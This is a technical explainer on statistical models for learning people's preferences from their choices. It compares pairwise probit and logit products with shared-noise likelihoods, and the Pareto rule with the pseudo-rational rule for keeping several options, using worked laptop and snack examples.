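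Both models also need data from more than one choice set. Betancourt warns that a single set can't show a learner how options substitute for each other. If the commuter always has the car and both buses available, a split of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 fits equal utilities with shared noise just as well as a better car with independent noise. The learner can only tell these explanations apart by observing choices when one bus is missing. The car's share stays at 1/2 if the noise is shared and rises to 2/3 if it is independent.

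### Two probit likelihoods for one pick

Shared noise also matters when no two options are alike, because every comparison behind a single pick involves the chosen option. Suppose the person picks option o from A and rejects everything else. Benavoli and colleagues use a plain product of pairwise probit terms:

Π Φ((u(o) − u(v))/σ), with one factor for each rejected option v in R(A).

This formula treats the pick as a series of separate comparisons, each with a fresh error. Siivola and colleagues instead suppose that the person forms one noisy impression of each option and picks the best. In terms of utilities, their likelihood is

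∫ N(w; 0, s²) × Π Φ((u(o) + w − u(v))/s) dw.

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise on each option, w is the noise on the chosen option o, and N(w; 0, s²) is the normal density of w. The rejected options have independent noise, so for any given w, the chance that o beats all of them is the product of its chances of beating each one with that same w. The integral averages this product over w.

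With a single rejected option, the two formulas agree if σ = √2 × s. With more than one, the plain product is always smaller. Take two rejected options and call their factors f(w) and g(w). Both increase with w, so if w and w′ are two independent draws of the noise, f(w) − f(w′) and g(w) − g(w′) have the same sign whenever the draws differ, and their product is positive. The average of this product is 2(E[fg] − E[f]E[g]), where E is the average over the noise, so E[fg] is larger than E[f]E[g]. E[fg] is the shared-noise likelihood, and E[f] and E[g] are the pairwise probit terms. The same argument covers more rejected options, one factor at a time.

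The result holds only with the √2. Benavoli and colleagues state it with the same σ in both formulas, which makes it false even for two options, because the product is larger whenever o is the better option. Siivola and colleagues use the correct scale.

*One-vs-Each Approximation to Softmax for Scalable Estimation of Probabilities* (2016) shows that under logit, too, the product of the pairwise probabilities is never larger than the probability of choosing the option from the whole set. *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives a one-line proof. Each rejected option v has its own α = e^(−β(u(o) − u(v))), where o is the chosen option. The multinomial logit probability is 1/(1 + Σα), and the product of the pairwise probabilities is 1/Π(1 + α). The denominator Π(1 + α) expands to 1 + Σα plus nonnegative terms, so the product can't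 be larger. Both papers use the product as an approximation because it is easier to compute, and neither offers it as a theory of how people choose.

### Three equal options

When the woman likes all three snacks equally, each snack beats both of the others with probability 1/3 under shared noise and 1/4 under fresh noise, as before. The three probabilities given by the product therefore add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

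The rest is the probability of a cycle. Three independent pairwise comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Each snack wins both of its comparisons in two of them. The remaining two are cycles, such as when the brownie beats the apple, the apple beats the crisps and the crisps beat the brownie. No snack beats both of the others in a cycle, so the product formula leaves her choice undefined.

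One could assume that she starts again whenever this happens. The learner would then divide each option's product by the sum of the products for all the options, which restores 1/3 for each snack. That sum varies with the utilities, from close to 1 when one option is far better than the rest to its lowest value when all the options are equally good. A learner who leaves it out therefore underestimates how likely equal utilities are.

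| Equal options in the set | Correct probability of each | Product for each | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

### Counting one pick several times

Say the woman picks the brownie from ten snacks, and the learner began with two equally likely possibilities. Either she likes the brownie so much more that she would always pick it, or she likes all ten equally. The pick has probability 1 in the first case and 1/10 in the second, so the learner should now be 91% sure that she likes the brownie more. If it instead multiplies the probabilities of the brownie beating each of the other nine snacks, the odds are 512 to 1 and it is 99.8% sure. The product treats one pick as nine independent wins, although a single randomly high impression of the brownie could have produced all nine.

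More picks don't fix this overconfidence. If the learner uses logit and sees many picks from the same ten snacks, the product of pairwise terms and multinomial logit give the same best-fitting utilities, because both fit best when the odds between any two snacks match the ratio of their picks. But when n options are close in utility, the log of the product falls away from its peak about n/2 times as steeply as it should. Each pick from ten snacks therefore counts as about five, and with plenty of data the learner's margin of error is less than half the correct size. With probit, the estimates are also off. For three snacks of nearly equal utility, the estimated gaps in utility are about an eighth too large.

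Siivola and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small test. They fitted a simple curve to two rounds of picks and compared the results with those from a slow but accurate sampling method. The method based on the product gave a posterior that was too narrow. This may be partly because the method also approximates the posterior with a bell curve, which often understates uncertainty by itself.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that neither likelihood is correct in general. A laptop shopper can read the specifications exactly, so they think it makes more sense to assume she can't tell similar laptops apart than to assume she sees each one's utility with noise. They warn that using either likelihood when the other is correct can bias the posterior. Their point about where errors come from is fair, but a shopper who picks one laptop has made only one choice, so any model of that choice needs probabilities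 that add up to 1 across the laptops.

Splitting a ranking into pairs has the same effect as splitting a pick. If the woman ranks three equally good snacks, each of the six orders has probability 1/6, but multiplying the three pairwise terms gives each order only 1/8. The six orders then sum to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is again the probability of a cycle.

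## Rules for choosing several options and rejecting the rest

People who are allowed to keep several options often do. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 sets of two, three or four gift-card bundles and let them keep as many as they liked from each. They kept a single bundle from 84% of the pairs, but only 46% of the sets of three and 29% of the sets of four.

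The formulas for a single pick cover only answers in which the person keeps exactly one option. If she can keep any number of the n options, as long as she keeps at least one, there are 2^n − 1 possible answers instead of n. That is 7 answers for three options and 1,023 for ten. Before a learner can assign probabilities to all these answers, it needs a rule for which subset a person would keep if she made no mistakes.

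### Equally good, or impossible to compare

Suppose a shopper looks at three laptops, keeps a fast one and a light one, and rejects an old one. As with a single pick, rejecting the old one means she prefers something else in the set, but here she could prefer the fast laptop, the light one or both.

The two laptops she kept are harder to interpret, and Benavoli and Azzimonti describe two readings. In the traditional one, she considers each of them at least as good as everything else in the set, so she is indifferent between them. In the more general one, they are *incomparable*, meaning neither is better than the other overall.

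Benavoli and colleagues give two reasons why options can be incomparable. Her criteria may conflict, as speed and weight do here, or she may not know her own utility function yet, for example because she hasn't found out whether she will use the laptop for simulations or office work. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) makes a related distinction between indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs. Someone can know exactly what she wants and still be unable to choose, because she has no definite view of how likely each option is to provide it.

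Economists have commonly assumed that choices can only reveal complete preferences, in which a person who doesn't prefer either of two options is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell indifference from an inability to compare. Suppose the shop adds a new version of the fast laptop that is slightly faster and slightly lighter. If she was indifferent between the old version and the light laptop, she must prefer the new version to both. If she couldn't compare them, a slight improvement probably won't change that, and she will keep both the new version and the light laptop.

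That second pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. When a person can keep several options, the axiom requires that if she keeps x and rejects y from one set, she never keeps y from any set that contains x. When all three laptops are available, she keeps the light one and rejects the old version of the fast one, but she kept both when they were the only two available. Her reasoning is sound, so the axiom is too strict for incomparable options, and Eliaz and Ok build their theory on a weaker one.

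The usual Gaussian process prior rules out exact ties, so a learner that uses it treats any two options the person keeps together as incomparable.

### The Pareto rule and the pseudo-rational rule

A single utility function can't make two options incomparable, because any two numbers can be compared. Under the two standard rules, the person therefore has several utility functions, u₁ to u_d. One option *dominates* another if it has higher utility on all of them.

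- Under the *Pareto rule*, she keeps every option that no other option in the set dominates.
- Under the *pseudo-rational rule*, she keeps every option that is the best in the set on at least one utility function. In symbols, C(A) is the union of the sets argmax u_k(o) over k = 1, …, d, where o ranges over the options in A.

Here are three laptops on which the rules disagree.

| Laptop | Utility for speed | Utility for lightness |
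|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| Light | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| Middling | −1 | −1 |

The middling laptop is lighter than the fast one and faster than the light one, so neither dominates it. Under the Pareto rule she keeps all three. But the middling laptop is neither the fastest nor the lightest, so under the pseudo-rational rule she keeps only the other two.

She would keep any laptop under the Pareto rule that she keeps under the pseudo-rational rule, because nothing can dominate a laptop that beats all the others on one utility function. The reverse fails more often as the number of utility functions grows. If ten laptops have two unrelated utilities each, she keeps an average of 2.9 under the Pareto rule and 1.9 under the pseudo-rational rule. With four utilities, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. Without ties, a person with two utility functions can keep at most two options under the pseudo-rational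 rule but might keep all ten under the Pareto rule.

The rules also give rejections different meanings. Under the Pareto rule, each rejected option is dominated by at least one option she kept. An option that dominates it may also have been rejected, but then another option dominates that one, and since every step raises all the utilities, the chain must end at an option she kept. Under the pseudo-rational rule, there may be no option that dominates the rejected one. She rejects the middling laptop even though neither of the others is both faster and lighter. The learner can conclude only that some laptop in the set is faster and some laptop, perhaps a different one, is lighter.

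The same split appears when the uncertainty is about facts. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, consider two bets and a sure thing. One bet pays 1 if some event happens, the other pays 1 if it doesn't, and the sure thing pays 0.4 either way. All the person knows is that the event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each probability in that range gives her a different utility function, namely the expected payoff. They compare three rules:

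- Maximality, which is the Pareto rule applied to bets, keeps all three options. The sure thing beats one bet if the probability is below 0.4 and the other if it is above 0.6, so neither bet dominates it.
- Coherent choice, the pseudo-rational rule applied to bets, keeps only the two bets. Whatever the probability is, one of them has an expected payoff of at least 0.5.
- Γ-maximin keeps only the sure thing, because its worst expected payoff is 0.4 and each bet's is 0.25.

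So three people with the same beliefs and tastes could give three different answers. A learner who assumes the wrong rule will get their values wrong even if they make no mistakes.

### Three conditions

Three conditions on the choices alone, with no mention of utility, are enough to describe both rules.

- *Chernoff*: if she keeps an option from a set, she also keeps it from any smaller set that contains it. If she keeps the brownie when there are also crisps and an apple, she still keeps it when the crisps run out.
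- *Expansion*: if she keeps an option from each of two sets, she also keeps it from the two sets combined. If she keeps the brownie when the alternative is an apple, and again when the alternative is crisps, she keeps it when all three are on the table.
- *Aizerman*: if some of the options she rejects disappear, she doesn't start keeping others that she rejected. If she keeps only the brownie from the three snacks and the apple then runs out, she doesn't go back for the crisps.

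*Choice functions over a finite set* (Moulin, 1985) collects the theorems that connect these conditions to the rules. A choice function follows the Pareto rule for some finite list of utility functions if and only if it satisfies all three conditions. It follows the pseudo-rational rule for some such list if and only if it satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman. Moulin notes that none of the main results is original, and *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* (Lahiri, 1999) traces the pseudo-rational theorem to Aizerman and Malishevski (1981).

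The Pareto rule satisfies all three. Chernoff holds because removing options can't create a dominating rival. Expansion holds because a rival that dominates an option in the combined set must come from one of the two original sets. Aizerman holds because every rejected option is dominated by one she kept, so it stays rejected when other rejected options are removed.

The pseudo-rational rule satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman for similar reasons, but it can violate Expansion, as in the example of the three laptops. She keeps the middling laptop when the only alternative is the fast one, because the middling one is lighter. She also keeps it when the only alternative is the light one, because the middling one is faster. When both alternatives are present, she rejects it.

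The other half of the pseudo-rational theorem is more surprising, because it produces utility functions from choices alone. *Theory Choice_Functions*, a collection of computer-checked proofs, constructs them as rankings. Suppose she keeps x from a set B, and we want a ranking in which x is the best option in B. We start with all the options. As long as she would keep something outside B from those that remain, we put it next in the ranking and remove it. Eventually, everything she would keep from the remaining options is in B. By Aizerman, she would then keep x too, so we put x next. We rank the rest in the same way, always adding something she would keep from what remains. Nothing ranked above x is in B, so x is the best option in B. The top-ranked option in any set is also one she would keep from that set. When we ranked it, she would have kept it from all the remaining options, which included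 the whole set, so by Chernoff she keeps it from the set too. Building such a ranking for every set B and every x she keeps from it gives the full list.

With three options, we can count how many choice functions each rule excludes. There are three pairs, with 3 possible answers each, and one set of three, with 7, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible choice functions.

| Rule | Choice functions that fit it |
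|---|---|
| One utility function, no ties | 6 |
| One utility function, ties allowed | 13 |
| Pareto rule | 19 |
| Pseudo-rational rule | 22 |
| No rule | 189 |

Each row includes all the choice functions in the rows above it. The six that the Pareto rule adds all have the pattern of the improved laptop, in which one option beats another and the third is incomparable to both. The three that the pseudo-rational rule adds all have the pattern of the middling laptop. Even the pseudo-rational rule, the looser of the two, makes strong predictions, since it excludes 167 of the 189 choice functions.

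### When a violation is a mistake

The Chernoff and Aizerman conditions together are equivalent to *path independence*. A shopper who satisfies it can shortlist laptops at one shop, then choose from that shortlist and a second shop's laptops together, and she will end up with the same laptops as if she had seen everything at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes path independence as the usual minimal requirement of rationality, but sensible people can violate it.

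Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that judging whether choices are consistent requires looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. This violates the Chernoff condition, because he takes the medium slice from three but not from two, yet he is being polite rather than making an error. Luce and Raiffa have a similar example, in which a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The longer menu is evidence about the steak, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak.

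One reply is that these examples describe the options in too little detail. Taking the largest slice on the plate is a different act from taking the same slice when a larger one is available, and the violation disappears once we treat them as different options. This is reasonable for the guest, but the learner can then combine evidence about a slice from different choice sets only if it knows which features of the set matter. And if every option counts as new in every set, no choices can contradict each other, so the learner can't use them to detect mistakes.

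Violations of Aizerman are harder to defend. Suppose someone prefers the brownie to the apple and the apple to the crisps, but has no view on how the brownie compares with the crisps. From all three, she keeps only the brownie, because the apple rules out the crisps. If the apple runs out, she keeps both the brownie and the crisps. Her choices satisfy Chernoff and Expansion, so her choices from pairs determine all the others. But she keeps the crisps only when the apple is missing, even though she would have rejected the apple anyway. Most people would probably correct this if someone pointed it out, since the two preferences imply that the brownie is better than the crisps.

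Whether it is a mistake to violate Expansion depends on what happens after the choice. Suppose speed and lightness matter for two different jobs, and the shopper will find out which job she has before she buys. She then has no reason to keep the middling laptop on her shortlist, because for either job she has something better. If she must buy before she knows, rejecting it needs another argument. Seidenfeld and colleagues have one for the sure thing. A fair coin toss between the two bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the event's probability, which is better than 0.4. They cite a theorem by Pearce (1984) that an option that isn't the best under any probability is always worse than some random mixture of the others. The middling laptop fails in the same way, since tossing a coin between the fast laptop and the light one gives an average of −0.65 on both utilities. (This argument needs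 the distances between utilities to mean something, which they don't if utility is only ordinal.)

The coin toss doesn't justify every rejection under the pseudo-rational rule. If a good all-rounder with utilities of −0.1 for speed and −0.1 for lightness replaces the middling laptop, it is almost the best on both criteria, and no coin toss between the other two laptops beats it. If she had to give speed and lightness weights that add up to 100%, the all-rounder would have the highest weighted average for any weight on speed between about 18% and 82%. But under the pseudo-rational rule she rejects it because it comes second on both criteria. The rule makes sense here only if her list of utility functions also includes compromises between speed and lightness, just as the list for the bets includes every probability between the two extremes. With only the two pure criteria, the Pareto rule better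 describes a careful shopper, although under that rule she also keeps the middling laptop.

Evidence about which of these patterns people follow is limited. In Gerasimou's experiment, each participant received a bundle from one randomly drawn set. Participants who had kept some of that set's bundles could take any of them, but lost part of their cash payment if they switched to one they had rejected. Those who had kept every bundle got a random one. Gerasimou interprets keeping several bundles as indifference between them. If so, one utility function with ties approximately fits 100 of the 138 participants, 83% of whom were indifferent between at least two bundles. But participants who couldn't compare two bundles also had a reason to keep both, because they could then put off the decision without losing money.

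A newer version of the study adds a treatment in which people could avoid or delay a choice for a small expected cost. There, Gerasimou finds that utility maximisation best explains 33% of participants and models with incomparable options best explain another 22%. None of the models explains the remaining 45% or so well. The approximate fits allow many errors. In the earlier version, Gerasimou counted a participant as a utility maximiser if one utility function fitted at least 35 of the 50 choices, and the average participant had about 11 choices that didn't fit.

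## A likelihood for chosen and rejected items that tolerates errors

If even one answer contradicts a list of utility functions, the Pareto and pseudo-rational rules give that list a likelihood of zero, as the error-free rule for single picks does. Benavoli and colleagues make the Pareto rule tolerate errors in the same way that probit does for a single comparison. They assign a probability to each judgement that one laptop beats another on some criterion, then combine these probabilities into a likelihood for the whole answer.

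### The probability that one option dominates another

The probability that the shopper judges option x to be better than option y on all d utility functions, and so to dominate it, is

D(x, y) = Π Φ((u_i(x) − u_i(y))/σ), with one factor for each utility function i = 1, …, d.

Each factor is the probit probability that she judges x better on one criterion. If x is ahead by σ on both speed and lightness, D(x, y) is 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71. The probability that she gets both criteria wrong, D(y, x), is 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.03. In the remaining 27% of cases she gets one criterion right and the other wrong, so each laptop seems better in one way and she keeps both.

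In this model, when one laptop is clearly better, a shopper who errs usually keeps both laptops rather than only the worse one. This error becomes more likely as the number of criteria grows. If x is ahead by σ on each of five criteria, D(x, y) is only 0.42, and she keeps both laptops 58% of the time. A learner that adds utility functions must therefore also infer wider gaps or less noise to explain the same rejections.

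### Putting the likelihood together

In an error-free Pareto answer, no kept option dominates another, and every rejected option is dominated by at least one kept option. Each condition contributes one type of factor to the likelihood.

For two kept options o and o′, the factor is 1 − D(o, o′) − D(o′, o), the probability that neither dominates the other. For a rejected option v, 1 − D(o, v) is the probability that a particular kept option o fails to dominate it. Multiplying these over all the kept options gives the probability that they all fail, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds. The full likelihood of keeping C(A) and rejecting R(A) is

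Π [1 − D(o, o′) − D(o′, o)] × Π [1 − Π (1 − D(o, v))].

The first product runs over all pairs of kept options, the second over all rejected options v, and the inner one over all kept options o. If she keeps four laptops out of ten, there are six factors for pairs and six for rejections. If she chooses on several occasions, the learner multiplies the likelihoods.

The rejection factor is high if any kept option is likely to dominate v, so the learner can't tell from it which one did. In simulations, Benavoli and colleagues found utilities harder to recover from sets of five options than from sets of three, which they attribute to this ambiguity.

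### A worked example

Benavoli and Azzimonti give an example with two utility functions and σ = 1.

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 0.2 | 0 |
| o₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| o₃ | −1 | −1 |
| o₄ | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Options o₁ and o₂ are close, and each is slightly better than the other on one utility. Both dominate o₃ and o₄. An error-free Pareto chooser would therefore keep o₁ and o₂ from either {o₁, o₂, o₃} or {o₁, o₂, o₄}. The person in the example keeps both from the first set but only o₁ from the second.

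For the first choice, we need the probability that neither o₁ nor o₂ dominates the other:

- D(o₁, o₂) = Φ(0.1) × Φ(−0.2) = 0.540 × 0.421 = 0.227
- D(o₂, o₁) = Φ(−0.1) × Φ(0.2) = 0.460 × 0.579 = 0.267
- Pair factor: 1 − 0.227 − 0.267 = 0.506

We also need the probability that at least one of them dominates o₃:

- D(o₁, o₃) = Φ(1.2) × Φ(1) = 0.745
- D(o₂, o₃) = Φ(1.1) × Φ(1.2) = 0.765
- Rejection factor: 1 − 0.255 × 0.235 = 0.940

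The likelihood of the first choice is 0.506 × 0.940 = 0.48.

In the second choice only o₁ is kept, so there are no pairs of kept options, and o₁ must dominate both rejected options. The likelihood is D(o₁, o₂) × D(o₁, o₄) = 0.227 × 0.524 = 0.12. Together the two choices have a likelihood of about 0.057. Under the error-free rule it would be zero, because o₁ doesn't dominate o₂. If all four options were equally good on both utilities, the likelihood would be 0.014, so the two choices are about 4 times as likely under the utilities in the table.

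The formula also gives a likelihood for every other answer she could have given to the first set.

| Options kept from {o₁, o₂, o₃} | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| o₁ and o₂ (the error-free answer) | 0.476 |
| o₂ only | 0.204 |
| o₁ only | 0.169 |
| o₂ and o₃ | 0.061 |
| o₁ and o₃ | 0.057 |
| all three | 0.026 |
| o₃ only | 0.0003 |

The most likely mistakes are dropping o₁ or o₂, which are hard to tell apart. Keeping only o₃, the worst option, is by far the least likely.

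### Less noise, more noise and a single utility

As σ shrinks to zero, every Φ term approaches 0 or 1 unless two utilities are exactly equal. The likelihood then approaches 1 for the Pareto answer and 0 for all others, as under the exact rule. In the example, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raises the likelihood of the first choice from 0.48 to 0.83 and lowers that of the second from 0.12 to 0.02. If σ is very large, every Φ term is close to 1/2, and the learner can infer almost nothing about the utilities from the choices.

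With a single utility function, D(x, y) is the probit probability that x beats y. If the person keeps only o, the likelihood is the product of Φ((u(o) − u(v))/σ) over the rejected options v. This is ordinary probit when there are two options, but with more than two, the product of pairwise terms counts one pick several times.

A single utility function also makes the pair factor exactly zero, because one of any two options must beat the other and Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. The model tolerates mistakes about which option is best, but however large σ is, it can't account for a person who keeps two options even once.

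If the model has a second utility function identical to the first, the probability of keeping both options is no longer zero. If x is ahead of y by z noise units on both functions, that probability is 2 × Φ(z) × Φ(−z). This is 50% when the two options are equally good, 27% when z = 1 and 4% when z = 2. The model then describes someone with one criterion who keeps both options when they are hard to tell apart. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes (Supplementary Material)*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga simulated 500 choices from pairs using one utility function and fitted a model with two. The two fitted curves coincided, so adding the extra utility function did not produce a false second criterion.

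This model needs the same protection against large mistakes as the plain probit model. Suppose x beats y by 5σ on both of two criteria. The probability of keeping only y is then Φ(−5)², or about 1 in 12 trillion, compared with 1 in 3.5 million with one criterion. The probability of keeping both is about 1 in 1.7 million. Misclicks are much more common than that. As before, the learner can mix in a lapse rate λ, now spread over all 2ⁿ − 1 possible answers. With two options and λ = 2%, every answer has a probability of at least about 0.7%. A misclick probably adds or drops one option rather than producing a random answer, so a more careful version would put most of λ on answers that differ from the intended one by a single option.

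### Checking that the probabilities add up to 1

The likelihoods of all the possible answers to one choice set should sum to 1. With two options they do, because the person keeps only x with probability D(x, y), only y with probability D(y, x), and both with the remaining probability.

In an earlier version of the model, the probabilities of the three answers don't even sum to 1. *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti, 2021) uses (1 − D(x, y)) × (1 − D(y, x)) as the pair factor. This treats "x does not dominate y" and "y does not dominate x" as independent events, although x and y can't dominate each other at the same time. The probabilities then sum to 1 + D(x, y) × D(y, x), which is 1.06 for two equally good options with two utilities. The 2023 formula fixes this by subtracting D(x, y) and D(y, x) from 1.

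The 2023 formula also falls short with three options. Suppose all three are equally good, and let p be the probability that a given option dominates another. There are seven possible answers.

| Options kept | Number of such answers | Likelihood of each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | p² |
| Two | 3 | (1 − 2p)(2p − p²) |
| Three | 1 | (1 − 2p)³ |

In the second row, 2p − p² is 1 − (1 − p)², the probability that at least one of the two kept options dominates the third. Multiplying out and adding up gives

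3p² + (6p − 15p² + 6p³) + (1 − 6p + 12p² − 8p³) = 1 − 2p³.

The missing 2p³ is the probability of a cycle, in which the first laptop dominates the second, the second dominates the third and the third dominates the first, or the reverse. Each direction has probability p³. No answer meets both conditions in a cycle, because keeping one laptop leaves another that it doesn't dominate, and keeping two or three means that one kept laptop dominates another. Real dominance can't form a cycle, but judged dominance can because the model gives each comparison its own errors.

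Graph theorists have studied the same two conditions. They draw an arrow from each option to every option that dominates it, and they call a set that meets both conditions a *kernel* (unrelated to the kernel of a Gaussian process). *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) with the theorem that a network without cycles has exactly one kernel. We can find it by keeping every option that nothing dominates, rejecting everything those options dominate, and repeating with what remains. A cycle of odd length has no kernel, and *More on discrete convexity* (2023) notes that a cycle of even length has two. If four laptops form a ring in which each dominates only the next, keeping either the first and third or the second and fourth meets both conditions.

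The likelihood of an answer is therefore the probability that it is a kernel of the judged dominances, and the likelihoods of all answers add up to the average number of kernels. Odd cycles lower this sum and even cycles raise it. When the options are equally good, odd cycles have the larger effect.

| Equal options in the set | Sum with one utility | Sum with two utilities | Sum with three utilities |
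|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Extra utilities help because dominance becomes rarer when an option must win on more criteria, so cycles become rarer too.

As with the product for single picks, the sum depends on the utilities, so it doesn't cancel in Bayes' rule. In the worked example, the likelihoods of the possible answers sum to 0.994 for the set with o₃ and 0.981 for the set with o₄, whose utility is closer to those of the other two options. The sum tends to fall further below 1 when the options are close in utility, so the learner will tend to infer utility gaps that are too wide or noise that is too small.

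With two utilities and three options, the error is at most about 3% for one choice, but over 200 choices from sets of three equal options it compounds to a factor of about 570 against the hypothesis that the options are equal. It also distorts comparisons between models with different numbers of utilities, because the error is much larger for a model with only one utility.

The remedy is again to divide each likelihood by the sum for its choice set. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) lists a similar correction for single picks. Prediction software that treats each option as a separate row of data loses the constraint that a shopper buys exactly one, and rescaling the probabilities within each choice set is one way to restore it. For single picks the sum has only n terms, but a shopper who can keep several of twenty laptops has over a million possible answers,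 so the exact correction is practical only for fairly small sets.

### Impressions that last through the whole choice

The formula gives every comparison a separate error, even when two comparisons involve the same laptop. Suppose the shopper instead forms one lasting impression of each laptop's speed and one of its lightness, then applies the Pareto rule to those impressions. Her comparisons then can't form a cycle, so the probabilities always sum to 1.

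We can work out both versions exactly for three equally good laptops and two criteria. If the impressions last, each criterion puts the laptops in a random order. A given laptop is first in both orders with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, in which case she keeps only that one.

| Answer | Fresh error in each comparison | Lasting impressions |
|---|---|---|
| One particular laptop | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| One particular pair | 0.219 | 0.167 |
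| All three | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The independence assumption has two opposite effects. If a kept laptop makes a lucky impression, it is more likely to dominate all its rivals at once, so the formula understates the probability that one laptop dominates several others. But if a rejected laptop makes a lucky impression, all the kept laptops are likely to fail to dominate it. The formula treats these failures as independent, so it overstates the chance that at least one kept laptop dominates the rejected one. For a rejected laptop exactly as good as each of two kept ones, the formula gives a 44% chance, compared with 39% if impressions last across comparisons.

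With a single utility and one kept option, the product of fresh errors is always the smaller of the two likelihoods once the scales match. In the table, where she can keep several options, the product is larger for a pair and smaller for the other answers, so a learner can't correct for the difference by assuming that the formula always errs in one direction.

As with single picks, fresh errors make the learner overconfident when someone keeps very little from a big set. Suppose a shopper keeps one laptop out of ten. If impressions last, the evidence that she would always keep only this laptop, rather than that she finds all ten equally good on both criteria, is 100 to 1. With fresh errors, it is 262,144 to 1, and dividing by the sum for the choice set reduces this ratio by only about a quarter.

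In the 2021 version, Benavoli and colleagues partly adopt lasting impressions. They add noise to each option's utilities and use the same noise for a rejected option when they compare it with each of the kept ones, but their formula draws new noise for a kept option each time it is compared with a different rejected one. They state that, with one utility, the formula becomes the shared-noise likelihood for a single pick. As printed, it instead gives the plain product of pairwise terms, because it draws new noise for the picked option in each comparison.

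Errors can also carry over from one criterion to another. A shopper who likes a laptop's design may overrate both its speed and its lightness. The product in D(x, y) assumes this doesn't happen. If the errors on both criteria were identical, each of two equally good laptops would have a 1/2 chance of dominating the other instead of 1/4, so she would never keep both.

The practical reason to assume fresh errors is that the likelihood is faster to compute, since the formula needs only ordinary Φ terms. With lasting impressions and ten laptops, the learner has to average over 20 noise terms, usually by simulation.

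### The pseudo-rational version

Benavoli and Azzimonti adapt the likelihood to people who keep only options that are the best on some criterion. They leave the pair factor alone and change the factor for a rejected option v to

Π [1 − Π Φ((u_i(v) − u_i(o))/σ)],

where the outer product runs over the utility functions i and the inner one over the kept options o. The inner product is the probability that v beats every kept option on criterion i. The whole factor is therefore the probability that, on each criterion, some kept option beats v. Different kept options can do so on different criteria.

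Their example uses the same utilities as the fast, light and middling laptops of the previous section, and adds a fourth laptop, the old one, with a utility of −2 on both criteria. The shopper keeps the fast and light laptops both when the third option is the middling laptop and when it is the old one. With σ = 1, the pair factor is 0.915 in both cases.

| Rejected laptop | Pareto likelihood | Pseudo-rational likelihood |
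|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.915 × 0.472 = 0.43 | 0.915 × 0.847 = 0.77 |
| Old | 0.915 × 0.899 = 0.82 | 0.915 × 0.991 = 0.91 |

As σ shrinks to zero, the pseudo-rational likelihood of both choices together approaches 1, while the Pareto likelihood approaches 0 because neither kept laptop dominates the middling one.

However, the unchanged pair factor checks only that no kept laptop dominates another, whereas the pseudo-rational rule requires each kept laptop to be the best at something. When the options are the fast, light and middling laptops, keeping all three passes the check, although the rule forbids it. As a result, the likelihoods of the seven possible answers sum to 1.39 instead of 1 when σ = 1. As σ shrinks, the likelihoods of the correct answer and of keeping all three both approach 1, so the sum approaches 2.

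This also means that the learner can't use the raw likelihoods to tell which rule a person follows. If one kept laptop beats v on every criterion, then each criterion has at least one kept laptop that beats v. The pseudo-rational rejection factor is therefore never smaller than the Pareto one, and the pair factors are the same under both rules. For any choices and any utilities, the pseudo-rational formula gives a likelihood at least as high as the Pareto formula does, even if the person follows the Pareto rule perfectly.

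Dividing by the sum for each set helps somewhat. If she keeps all three laptops, both raw likelihoods are 0.38. After division, the Pareto likelihood is still 0.38 and the pseudo-rational one falls to 0.28, so the answer favours the Pareto rule, as it should. But division doesn't fix the formula when σ is small, because it would then split the probability evenly between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

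Another model avoids this problem by assuming that the shopper makes one noisy pick for each criterion, such as the laptop that seems fastest and the laptop that seems lightest, and keeps every laptop she picked at least once. If s₁(x) and s₂(x) are the multinomial logit probabilities of picking x on the two criteria, she keeps x alone with probability s₁(x) × s₂(x), and keeps x and y with probability s₁(x) × s₂(y) + s₁(y) × s₂(x). These probabilities sum to 1 because she always makes exactly two picks. With β = 1.7, which roughly matches probit with σ = 1, she keeps the fast and light laptops 71% of the time. However, with two criteria she can never keep three laptops, so the learner needs a lapse rate to handle someone who does.

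### Fitting the wrong rule

A learner who uses the Pareto likelihood for a pseudo-rational shopper has to explain why the shopper rejected the middling laptop. The learner can raise σ, which makes almost any answer possible, or change the laptop's utilities so that another option dominates it.

For instance, the learner could lower the middling laptop's utility for lightness from −1 to −2, which wrongly implies that it is heavier than the fast laptop. This raises the Pareto rejection factor from 0.47 to 0.73. If she rejects the middling laptop in favour of the same two laptops ten times, the Pareto likelihood favours the false utilities over the true ones by 79 to 1. The pseudo-rational likelihood also favours them, because a worse laptop is always more likely to be rejected, but only by 2.2 to 1. More data from the same set would make the Pareto learner more confident in the false utilities.

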